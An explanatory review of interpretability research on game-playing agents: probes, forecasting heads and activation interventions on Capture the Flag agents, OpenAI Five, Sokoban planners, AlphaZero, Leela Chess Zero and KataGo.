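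FTW's value function can't settle the question because it adds all the expected rewards into one number. Liu and colleagues gave their football players a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, so the researchers could look at expected goals alone. They set up situations in which passing to a teammate should help, and checked whether the estimate for scoring was higher when the ball travelled towards the teammate than when it travelled away. For roughly the first ten hours of training it was lower, but this reversed as the players learned to cooperate. Such an estimate links a situation to a particular reward, which neither FTW's probes nor its value function can do.

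### No test of whether the agent uses what the probes find

Jaderberg and colleagues didn't change any of the decoded features to see whether FTW's behaviour changed. Their sensitivity analysis measures how the image affects a neuron, so it doesn't show how that neuron affects FTW's actions.

Researchers could start with the teammate neuron. FTW agents sometimes wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which makes sense while a teammate is carrying it home. During such a wait, researchers could hold the neuron at the level it has when no teammate is carrying the flag. If the agent then stopped waiting more often than it did after similar changes to other neurons, this would be evidence that it uses the neuron. If nothing changed, the agent might be ignoring whether a teammate has the flag or getting that information from other neurons. Other neurons may well still encode it,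 since the probes could recover it long before this neuron encoded it.

Liu and colleagues ran a related test on their football players, but changed the game instead of the activations. They moved one object to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. By the end of training, it had less than five times as much. The teammate's position had therefore gained influence on the policy relative to the ball's. The test shows that the player uses these positions, but not which activations carry the information, so it can't confirm that the policy depends on what a probe has found.

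## OpenAI Five: forecasting what the agent will do next

The probes on FTW predicted little more than a second ahead. OpenAI's researchers tried to predict much further ahead with OpenAI Five, an agent that plays the team game Dota 2. OpenAI (2019) announced it as the first AI to beat the world champions of an esports game.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, usually after destroying several defensive towers. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

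In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) asked whether their agent has planned to destroy a tower when a hero attacks it, or is just doing whatever damage it can at the moment. We can't tell from the reward, because the agent earns two-thirds of a building's reward gradually, as the building loses health, and the rest when it falls. An outer tower is worth 2.25 points before adjustments, so removing half its health earns 0.75 even if the tower survives. An agent that only ever did whatever damage it could at the moment would also destroy many towers.

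### An agent without a planner

OpenAI Five receives the game state 7.5 times a second as about 16,000 values, such as positions and health, rather than as pixels. After some processing, these values enter an LSTM with 4,096 cells, whose output feeds both the policy and the value function. A separate copy of the network controls each of the five heroes. The copies have the same weights and nearly the same inputs, but each has its own LSTM activations and an input that identifies its hero.

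The agent has no search procedure, learned simulator or high-level commands such as "attack the middle tower". But it has a reason to prepare for distant events, because under its final discount factor a reward one minute away keeps 93% of its value. Under FTW's discount factor, a reward ten seconds away kept only 22%.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) reasoned that something must keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches of play. They considered the LSTM's memory one of the only mechanisms that could do this, so they expected it to contain information about future plans.

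### What the predictors forecast

OpenAI (2018) had already added an output for the probability of winning, in order to inspect the agent's view of the game. Other early outputs predicted where a hero would be six seconds later, how many killing blows it would land and how many towers would be standing. The two later papers describe these predictors:

| Predicted quantity | How far ahead | Does its error reach the agent? |
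|---|---|---|
| Will the team win? | End of the game | Yes, with a very small weight |
| Where will this hero rank in wealth within its team? | End of the game | No |
| Will this hero help destroy a given enemy building? | Fades over about 2 minutes | No |
| Will the enemy destroy a building of the agent's team? | Fades over about 2 minutes | No |
| Will this hero reach a given part of the map? | Fades over about 2 minutes | No |
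| How much gold, how many rewards for kills and how many penalties for dying will follow? | Fades over about 2 minutes | No |

Each predictor is a small network of fully connected layers that takes the LSTM's output, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. All are detached decoders except the win predictor, whose errors Berner and colleagues also used to train the LSTM "for historical reasons". This may have added a little information about winning to the LSTM, but the value function already trains it to estimate future rewards, including the reward for a win.

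One predictor also affects play, because a hand-written script uses its wealth forecast to decide which hero buys items that the whole team needs. Human teams give this job to their poorest player.

### Labels for events that haven't happened yet

The agent learns from slices of play 34 seconds long, without waiting for the game to finish. If a tower falls a minute after a slice begins, the slice doesn't contain the right answer. Raiman and colleagues solved this by using the predictor's own output at the end of the slice in place of the missing future, as algorithms that train value functions do.

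They worked backwards through each slice to compute the labels. For an event such as the fall of a tower, the label at step t is:

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. For gold, kills and deaths, the label is a discounted sum, yₜ = γ · yₜ₊₁ + xₜ. In both cases γ is 1 − 1/900, so the label for a single tower's fall is 0.78 30 seconds beforehand, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds.

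Because of this discount, an output of 0.61 might mean that the tower is certain to fall in one minute, or that it has a 78% chance of falling in half a minute. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these outputs as probabilities. The win predictor has no discount, so its output can be read as a probability if the predictor is well calibrated.

### Thirty to ninety seconds of warning

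Raiman and colleagues fitted predictors to versions of the agent from different points in training and tested them on 1,000 games the agent played against itself. They turned each output into a yes or no using a cut-off chosen on 4,000 other games.

Forecasts of the agent's own attacks on buildings were most accurate after about 10,000 versions. Forecasts of the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. With longer training, correct forecasts also came further in advance. The paper shows these results only as curves, without a table of accuracy at 30, 60 or 90 seconds. According to the abstract, there is evidence of planning "minutes before" the agent carries out a subgoal, but the introduction and conclusion give a lead time of 30 to 90 seconds.

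The cut-off partly determines the lead time. With a cut-off of 0.5, a well-calibrated predictor can't forecast a tower's fall more than 83 seconds ahead, even if the fall is already certain, because the label is below 0.5 until then. With a cut-off of 0.1, it could forecast the fall more than four and a half minutes ahead, but probably with many more false alarms. The plot of the earliest correct forecasts doesn't count false alarms, though the F1 score does.

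### Two games against the world champions

OpenAI Five beat the champion team OG 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Raiman and colleagues drew the forecasts on a map of each game, with lines from the heroes to the buildings they were predicted to attack and the places they were predicted to reach within a minute.

In the first game, the lines pointed to the enemy towers in the middle of the map. After 55 seconds, the team was about to destroy them and the forecasts included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the forecasts moved from one tower to another in the same way, but 36 seconds later an enemy hero arrived to defend the second tower and the predictor stopped forecasting an attack.

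Berner and colleagues followed the forecasts for individual heroes in the first game. Often all five heroes were forecast to join an attack, and they did. When the forecasts left out one or two heroes, those heroes were busy elsewhere in the replay. In one case, which Berner and colleagues describe as a change of plan, the forecasts for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. The team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later.

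The win forecast fell about 5 minutes into the game, when the agent lost several heroes, and reached 95% after the agent killed three enemy heroes at about 18 minutes. Berner and colleagues also replayed this game to a second agent, trained from scratch, at many stages of its training. The second agent's forecasts gradually converged on those of the agent that had played the game.

### A forecast doesn't need a plan

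A hero could follow one rule at every step: walk to the nearest enemy tower and attack it. If one tower is 60 seconds away and another is 80, each step toward the nearer tower keeps it the nearest, so the hero makes the same choice until it arrives. A predictor given the hero's position could forecast the attack a minute ahead, even though the hero has no memory and no representation of the future.

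A plan here means a representation of a future outcome that the agent uses to choose its present actions. Several of OpenAI's own forecasts can't come from reading a plan already under way, because the win predictor made them before the agent had taken any action. Before the first match of August 2018, it gave the agent a 95% chance of winning based on the two teams' heroes. It gave 76.2% before the second match and 2.9% before the third, for which the audience had picked the agent's heroes. The agent won the first two matches and lost the third, though three results are too few to check the percentages.

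The agent doesn't plan to die, but the death forecast rises when a hero is in danger. In one sequence that Raiman and colleagues show, it rose and then fell as the hero narrowly escaped. The predictors could also forecast the enemy's attacks from the agent's own state, even though the agent has no access to the enemy's LSTM. If the agent's state supports forecasts of events that the agent doesn't intend or control, a successful forecast of its own attacks may rest on the same kind of information.

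The value function estimates future rewards, and falling towers bring large ones. Training therefore favours an LSTM state from which a simple output can predict that a tower is likely to fall, whether or not the policy uses this information to choose where the hero goes.

### The missing baseline

Training the same predictor on only the agent's current observations, with the same games and labels, would show how much the visible situation explains. If this version forecast attacks as early and as accurately as the original, the original's forecasts would give no reason to think the agent had a plan. Neither paper reports this comparison.

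Other work shows that a predictor can forecast some events in Dota 2 without access to any player's internal state. *Time to Die* (Katona, Spick and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on 7,311 matches between professional and semi-professional human players to predict which heroes will die within five seconds. The network uses 287 features per hero, including health, position and distance to other heroes. Deaths made up only about 1% of the data, but the network predicted 72.5% of them, and 37.7% of the deaths it predicted occurred.

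This network's precision dropped sharply when Katona and colleagues extended the window towards 20 seconds, so a baseline for OpenAI Five might also do poorly at 30 to 90 seconds. But towers don't move and heroes need time to reach them, so attacks on towers may be easier than deaths to forecast that far ahead.

Even clearly beating this baseline wouldn't prove that the agent plans, because the LSTM can also improve a forecast by encoding where an enemy was before it disappeared from view. A stricter baseline would be a recurrent network that receives everything the agent has observed and done, and is trained only to forecast. The agent state can't contain more information than this history, so if forecasts from the agent state were still better, that would mean only that the state holds the relevant information in a more convenient form.

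*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did include a baseline that used only the current observation. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Linear probes on the agent's state predicted its actions 1 to 10 steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the observation did. The researchers rejected the idea that the agent plans by storing a fixed list of its next actions, but they used interventions to confirm a different kind of plan, so poor forecasts of actions don't rule out planning either.

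Interventions would be the best test for OpenAI Five too. Researchers could change the LSTM's activations so that the predictor's output switches from the middle tower to the top one, and see whether the heroes change direction. Raiman and colleagues conclude that goals and representations of long action sequences emerged in the agent, but without such a test, that conclusion goes beyond their evidence.

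### Comparing agents that plan with agents that don't

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four agents that play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out sequences of actions in a learned simulator. DRC has no simulator, but it plays better when it has more time to compute, so the researchers classify it as planning implicitly. IMPALA is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that does poorly on tasks that require planning.

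For each agent, one predictor received only the current state of the puzzle and the agent's current action. Another also received part of the agent's internal computation. Both had two tasks:

- name all five of the agent's next actions, with no credit for getting only some right
- forecast whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square, painted blue, within five steps

The blue square did not affect the game or the reward. The researchers trained the predictors on up to 50,000 steps of play and tested them on 10,000 others.

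| Agent | Internal information | Gain for actions | Gain for the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The simulated sequence its search visited most | From 40% to 87% | Large |
| Thinker | All its simulated sequences | Similar to MuZero's | Large |
| DRC | The activations of its recurrent layers | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | Its last convolutional layer | Moderate | None |

In their conference slides, Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain "minimal" instead of moderate.

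MuZero's baseline predicts all five actions correctly 40% of the time. If the actions were equally hard to predict and the errors independent, that would mean getting each one right 83% of the time, so the visible state already reveals much of what MuZero does next. Under the same assumptions, access to the plan would raise the figure per action to 97%. The remaining errors arise partly because MuZero searches again after every step and can depart from the earlier plan.

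Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gains with DRC and IMPALA. The activations may contain plans, or they may just represent the puzzle in a form that a predictor can learn from more easily. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. OpenAI Five also acts without a simulator or a search, so the same ambiguity would remain even if its LSTM had beaten the baseline. The size of the gain might be very different, since a Sokoban player can see the whole puzzle and five steps is a much shorter horizon than 30 to 90 seconds of Dota 2.

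The results for the blue square depend on whether training encouraged each agent to encode it. DRC and IMPALA could ignore the square because it never affected their reward. An extra loss trained the explicit planners' simulators to reproduce the whole picture, including the square, so the planners' advantage on this task may come from that loss as much as from planning. IMPALA's predictor forecast the event slightly better when it also received the output of earlier layers, possibly because those layers still encoded the square.

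Chung and colleagues also tried forecasting without reading the agent's activations. They trained a separate simulator of the puzzle, ran DRC or IMPALA inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. When the simulator was accurate, the predictions of both actions and events were better than those based on the internal plans of MuZero and Thinker. Even IMPALA, which the researchers classify as a non-planning agent, was highly predictable this way.

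The method depends on the simulator's quality. To make accurate simulation difficult, the researchers shrank the simulator, randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves, or displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position. Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they used an explicit planner's internal plan than when they used a simulated run of DRC or IMPALA. A plan made with a faulty simulator can still show what the agent will try to do, whereas an agent running inside a faulty simulator may meet situations it never saw in training and behave unusually. For forecasts about the blue square, neither method was consistently better. Chung and colleagues suggest that the faulty simulators often mispredicted the event, so knowing the agent's next actions didn't help.

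## AlphaZero: finding human chess concepts in a self-taught player

OpenAI Five's predictors worked on a game where most of the map is hidden, whereas in chess both players see the whole board. The network's input therefore determines every fact about the position, and a probe on a chess program can only show which of these facts the network computes when choosing a move.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked whether its network had still learned concepts that people use, such as king safety.

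### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 that encode the current position, the seven previous positions, and details such as the right to castle. The input passes through 20 blocks of convolutional layers, each of which outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations in total. Each block adds its result to its input, so a feature can pass through many blocks unchanged. Two heads use the last block's output. The policy head gives a probability to each possible move, and the value head predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

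AlphaZero doesn't simply play the policy head's favourite move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position the search hasn't evaluated.
2. Run the network on that position to get move probabilities and a value.
3. Use the value to update the average for every move on the path.
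4. Repeat until there have been 800 simulations, then choose a move according to how often the search visited each one.

In a simplified form, the search picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found after the move, P is the policy head's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose there are two moves and c is 1. Move A has a P of 0.8, a Q of 0.1 and 90 visits, while move B has a P of 0.2, a Q of 0.3 and 10 visits. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.19 and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.48, so the search visits B next.

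Training uses the search to improve the network. If B ends up with 600 of the 800 visits, training moves the policy head's probability for B from 20% towards 75%. It also moves the value head's prediction towards the final result of the game. The network therefore learns to predict in one pass how a search would divide its visits, which favours encoding the consequences of moves.

AlphaZero was trained without auxiliary heads or human labels. If a probe finds a human concept in its network, that concept came from self-play, search and the rules of chess. The origin of a concept is clearer here than in Capture the Flag, where UNREAL's auxiliary heads also trained the agent.

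### A probe for every block and every stage of training

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a leading chess program that scores positions with formulas written by people. The formulas cover material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space, and their results add up to a total score. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, many of them simple questions such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing a more valuable piece).

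They fitted a linear probe for each concept at each of the 20 blocks and at many points during a million training steps. The probes for quantities minimised this loss:

loss = average squared error + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the weights

The second term pushes most of the weights to 0, so each probe uses only a small share of the 16,384 activations. This makes the probe less likely to fit its examples by chance.

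The positions came from 100,000 human games. The researchers typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They used the same positions throughout AlphaZero's training, so a change in a probe's score must come from a change in the network. In the water-maze study, by contrast, agents produced their own data, which confounded differences in behaviour with differences in encoding.

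For quantities the score is r². For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes", and rescaled the accuracy:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1

A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and one that guesses scores 0.

As controls, the researchers fitted one probe to the raw input, to show what the network's own computation adds, and another to predict a random number assigned to each position. Nothing about a position predicts such a number, so even a very powerful probe should score about 0 on new positions. The random target can expose mistakes such as test positions leaking into the data used to fit the probe, but it gives little evidence about whether the probe itself computes some of what researchers credit to the network. Comparing early and late stages of training is more informative, because the probe stays the same while the network improves.

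### What the network encodes, and where

Many concepts were easier to read from the trained network than from its input. The pattern differed from concept to concept:

| Concept | How well a linear probe reads it in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces one side has | Very well everywhere, including the input |
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after block 10 |
| Can the opponent checkmate in one move? | Better and better through the network |
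| Threats; imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has) | Best in early blocks, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Poorly, even in the best block |

The r² for Stockfish's total score was very low at first. It began to climb after 16,000 training steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at about 128,000. An r² of 0.75 means the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, or 3% of the way through training. AlphaZero adopted standard openings in roughly the same period, between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. A second training run produced very similar results.

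The network's design partly explains the gradual rise from block to block. Each convolutional filter covers only 3 by 3 squares, so information about a bishop at one end of a diagonal takes several blocks to reach the other end.

McGrath and colleagues interpret the checkmate-threat result as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probe does show that the network computes something about the opponent's possible moves. But whether the opponent can give checkmate depends on the current position, and a network could learn to recognise the typical positions without working through any moves. The later studies of Leela Chess Zero tested look-ahead more directly.

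The fall in scores for threats and imbalance could mean that the network uses this information in early blocks and then discards it, or that it re-encodes the information in a form a linear probe can't read. A probe on the last block alone would not have shown the fall. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a different chess network. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy dropped to 50–65% in deeper layers, even though the network relies on those layers to play well. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien", which is a stronger claim than the scores support, since a familiar concept in an unfamiliar code would give the same result.

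### The largest errors had something in common

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

In the middle of an exchange of queens, Stockfish's formula can ignore the coming capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to evaluate such positions by itself. The probe therefore seems to have picked up information about the capture that Stockfish's formula leaves out. Where the probe's prediction differs from Stockfish's score in these positions, the prediction may be the better judgement.

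This was the first combination of concept, block and training stage the researchers tried, so they didn't select it for its neat pattern. But the pattern comes from only a dozen extreme cases, and most of the probe's errors may have no such explanation.

### Predicting AlphaZero's judgement from human concepts

A probe predicts a concept from the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and predicted the value head's output v from the concepts:

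v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the values of the concepts, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The researchers fitted new weights for each stage of training to see how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

First they used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Then they used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled to make the weights comparable. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps onward. Space came late and had a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

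Kramnik's impressions fit this order. Before he saw the other results, the researchers gave him 100 random games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude grasp of material and the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp. In his view, the main advance by 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety.

The regression summarises which positions the value head rates highly. It doesn't show that the network calculates king safety and raises its rating as a result. Suppose the value head responds instead to the number of pieces near the king, which isn't among the six concepts, and this number has a correlation of 0.6 with Stockfish's measure of king safety. If we ignore the tanh and put everything on the same scale, a regression on king safety alone gives it a weight of 0.6, even though the network never computes Stockfish's measure. If we changed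 the position so that only Stockfish's measure rose, the value head's output would stay the same.

The weights also aren't evidence of an ultimate goal. The value head learned to predict wins, so a large weight on material may mean only that extra pieces usually lead to wins.

### The researchers' own doubts

McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two also occur together there. It can be impossible to edit a position so that one changes without the other. For example, if a queen that could be captured is shielding its own king from check, removing the queen ends the threat to it but puts the king in check.

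The penalty on weights can also make a probe miss a concept that the network represents well. For example, a network might have 64 activations, one per square, each of which turns on when the opponent's queen is on that square and can be captured. If the penalty leads the probe to put weight only on the 16 squares where this happens most often, it will miss the queen on the other 48. This may explain why concepts about pawns scored poorly, since there are many pawns and they spread across the board.

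There is no r² above which a concept counts as represented. McGrath and colleagues find a sharp rise in r² during training more convincing than any particular score, but say this is a matter of intuition. A successful linear probe also doesn't show that a concept is one of the network's main directions.

It is still unclear whether the network uses the concepts the probe finds. McGrath and colleagues considered changing the activations directly but didn't attempt it. They warned that this could put the network into a state that no real position produces, which might make its output meaningless. At about the same time, other researchers studied which concepts an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex represents and whether it uses them.

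### Concepts that had no name

Probes can only find concepts that researchers think to test for, so McGrath and colleagues also broke each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. One pattern in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But the researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns in later blocks, which are closer to AlphaZero's decisions.

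Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people may lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines from the same position, and looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the selected line scored higher. Such a direction might represent a plan that brings an advantage several moves later, or it might be a coincidence.

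They therefore applied two filters. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether this student chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To check that the concept was new, they tested whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could account for its direction better than activations from human games could.

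Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried a new set of puzzles. All four did better on the second set. They learned from examples alone, because these concepts are directions in a network and have no definition in words. But with so few players, some of the improvement could have come from practice with an unusual type of puzzle.

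This work doesn't depend on human definitions, and it judges a concept by whether someone can learn from it rather than by an arbitrary cut-off. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero uses the direction to choose moves. The student and the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, which could be instructive even if the direction were only a good way of selecting them.

### Looking ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

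Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off its search and tested whether the network alone looks ahead to future moves. The version they studied is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares.

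Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single winning move that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until later.

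They tested this with activation patching:

1. Alter the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changes but the weaker network's output hardly does.
2. Run Leela on the original board and on the altered one.
3. Run it on the original again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).

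Replacing the activations for the third move's destination square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

The method partly addresses McGrath and colleagues' concern about unnatural states, because the new activations come from a real run of the network on a similar board. Mixing activations from two boards may still create an unusual state, but if that alone disrupted the network, patching other squares should have disrupted it similarly.

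One attention head carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues set one of this head's attention values to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero together had a much smaller effect.

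They also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the activations. The probe, which compares pairs of squares much as an attention head does, was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same type of probe on an untrained network. On its own, this would be weak evidence of look-ahead, as with OpenAI Five's forecasts, because someone who knows the position well can often guess what comes next. The interventions show that this information also affects the network's choice of move.

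These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and don't show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

### How far ahead, and is it planning?

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, up to the third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. A probe for the seventh move did poorly, but better than on an untrained network, so the network may not look much further ahead than that.

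The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carries information back from the fifth move. It seems to respond to a pattern of squares, such as two moves to the same square followed by one elsewhere, wherever it occurs in the sequence. The network may therefore reuse one mechanism for near and distant moves.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. So Leela takes more than one line into account, and what happens later in each line affects how it divides its probability between the first moves.

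Even so, Cruz can't tell whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The network could have learned that a certain sacrifice is promising when a rook can reach a square beside a trapped king. The rook's destination would then influence the choice of the sacrifice even if the network never represented the position after the sacrifice. To demonstrate planning in a stronger sense, researchers would have to find that intermediate position in the network and show that later computation builds on it. The search used to train Leela goes through such positions, but the network may have learned only a shortcut to the search's results.

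### Finding the winning move and losing it again

A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the same Leela network to its policy head to see which move it would choose without the later layers. In many puzzles that Leela failed, an intermediate layer already favoured the right move, but a later layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty.

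The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination reduced the correct move's probability, and the probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step and lost first place only in the final stage of the last layer.

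The style of the moves changed. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, but 68% of Leela's replacements were quiet moves, with no capture or check. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas to measure which concepts each layer's preferred moves improved. In early and middle layers, these moves favoured attack, while in late layers they increasingly protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

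To test whether this shift was responsible, they used positions from ordinary play to find the direction in Leela's activations that would make its moves reduce the opponent's threats more, then pushed the activations the opposite way. At the second-to-last layer, this led Leela to choose the right moves in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

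This goes beyond McGrath and colleagues' value regression because it changes the network's internals and observes different moves. It is weaker evidence that caution had overridden a solution the network had already found. The reported figures imply that about 45% of the 519 new successes were puzzles that no layer had solved before, so in those cases the push can't have restored a lost solution. It may have made Leela bolder in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them reward a sacrifice. The push was also half as large as the average size of the activations, so the worry about unnatural states applies too, although a badly disrupted network would be unlikely to solve more puzzles.

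The policy and value heads also ranked moves differently. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela played. In those puzzles, a researcher who used the value head to predict Leela's move would have predicted a different move from the one it played.

The training objective did not favor these mistakes either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally produces the policy head's training target, on average 93% of its visits went to the correct move. They think such positions probably never came up in training, so Leela applied a preference for safer moves that works well in ordinary games. The complete program can still find the winning moves if it searches long enough, but the last layer's preference makes the search take longer.

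## KataGo: a Go program that predicts who will own each point

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, has a head that predicts which player will own each point of the board when the game ends. Players who study their games with KataGo can display this prediction as a map. KataGo also has a well-documented tendency to lose certain positions to opponents that beginners can beat, while estimating its own chance of winning at above 99%. Researchers can use these positions to test whether an extra head helps people detect when the rest of the network is wrong.

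In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround, and White typically gets an extra 7.5 for moving second. The player with the higher score wins.

### One result, 361 owners

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, by self-play with tree search. With this method, the value head learns only from who won each game. That result is noisy because a player can lose from a good position through a later mistake. The result depends on the score, and the score depends on who owns each point, so Wu added heads that predict the score and the owner of each point. The rules determine the correct predictions from the final board.

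For each point l and player p, the ownership head estimates the probability ô(l, p) that p will own l. The target o(l, p) is 1 if p ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it. The loss adds up the errors over the whole board:

ownership loss = −w · Σₗ Σₚ o(l, p) · log ô(l, p)

The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points, so the whole map counts as much as the prediction of the winner, whose loss also has a weight of 1.5.

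Another head gives a probability to every possible score difference, and two losses train it. The first depends only on the probability of the exact score:

exact-score loss = −0.02 · log p̂(true score)

The second also takes into account how far away the rest of the probability lies:

distance loss = 0.02 · Σₓ (P(x) − P̂(x))²

P̂(x) is the predicted probability of a score below x, and P(x) is 1 if the true score is below x and 0 otherwise. Suppose KataGo wins by 3.5 points, and two predictions each gave that score a probability of 1%. One put the remaining 99% on a win by 5.5 points, and the other put it on a win by 25.5. The first loss is 0.09 for both predictions. The second loss is 0.04 for the prediction that favored 5.5 and 0.43 for the one that favored 25.5.

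Wu's explanation for why this helps is that ownership targets show the network which part of the board it got wrong. Suppose the opponent is certain of 151 points, and three regions of 70 points each are undecided. If we ignore White's extra points, KataGo needs all three regions to win. The network estimates a 90% chance of owning each one, so if they are independent, its chance of winning is 0.9³, or 73%. KataGo then loses region C, and with it the game. The table shows the estimates after one learning step of size 1 on their log odds:

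| Region | Estimate before | Final owner | After learning from the result | After learning from ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | KataGo | 87% | 91% |
| B | 90% | KataGo | 87% | 91% |
| C | 90% | Opponent | 87% | 79% |

The result alone lowers all three estimates, although two of them were right. Such errors would average out over many games, but the network would need more games to learn the same thing.

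To measure the benefit, Wu trained several versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. The full version reached an Elo rating of 1329. The version without the ownership and score heads reached 1139, the largest drop for any of the six techniques. A 190-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. Training without these heads also took 1.65 times as long to reach the same level. The heads still helped at the end of these runs, when the programs played about as well as human professionals. Leaving out a different auxiliary head, which predicts the opponent's next move, lowered the rating to 1255.

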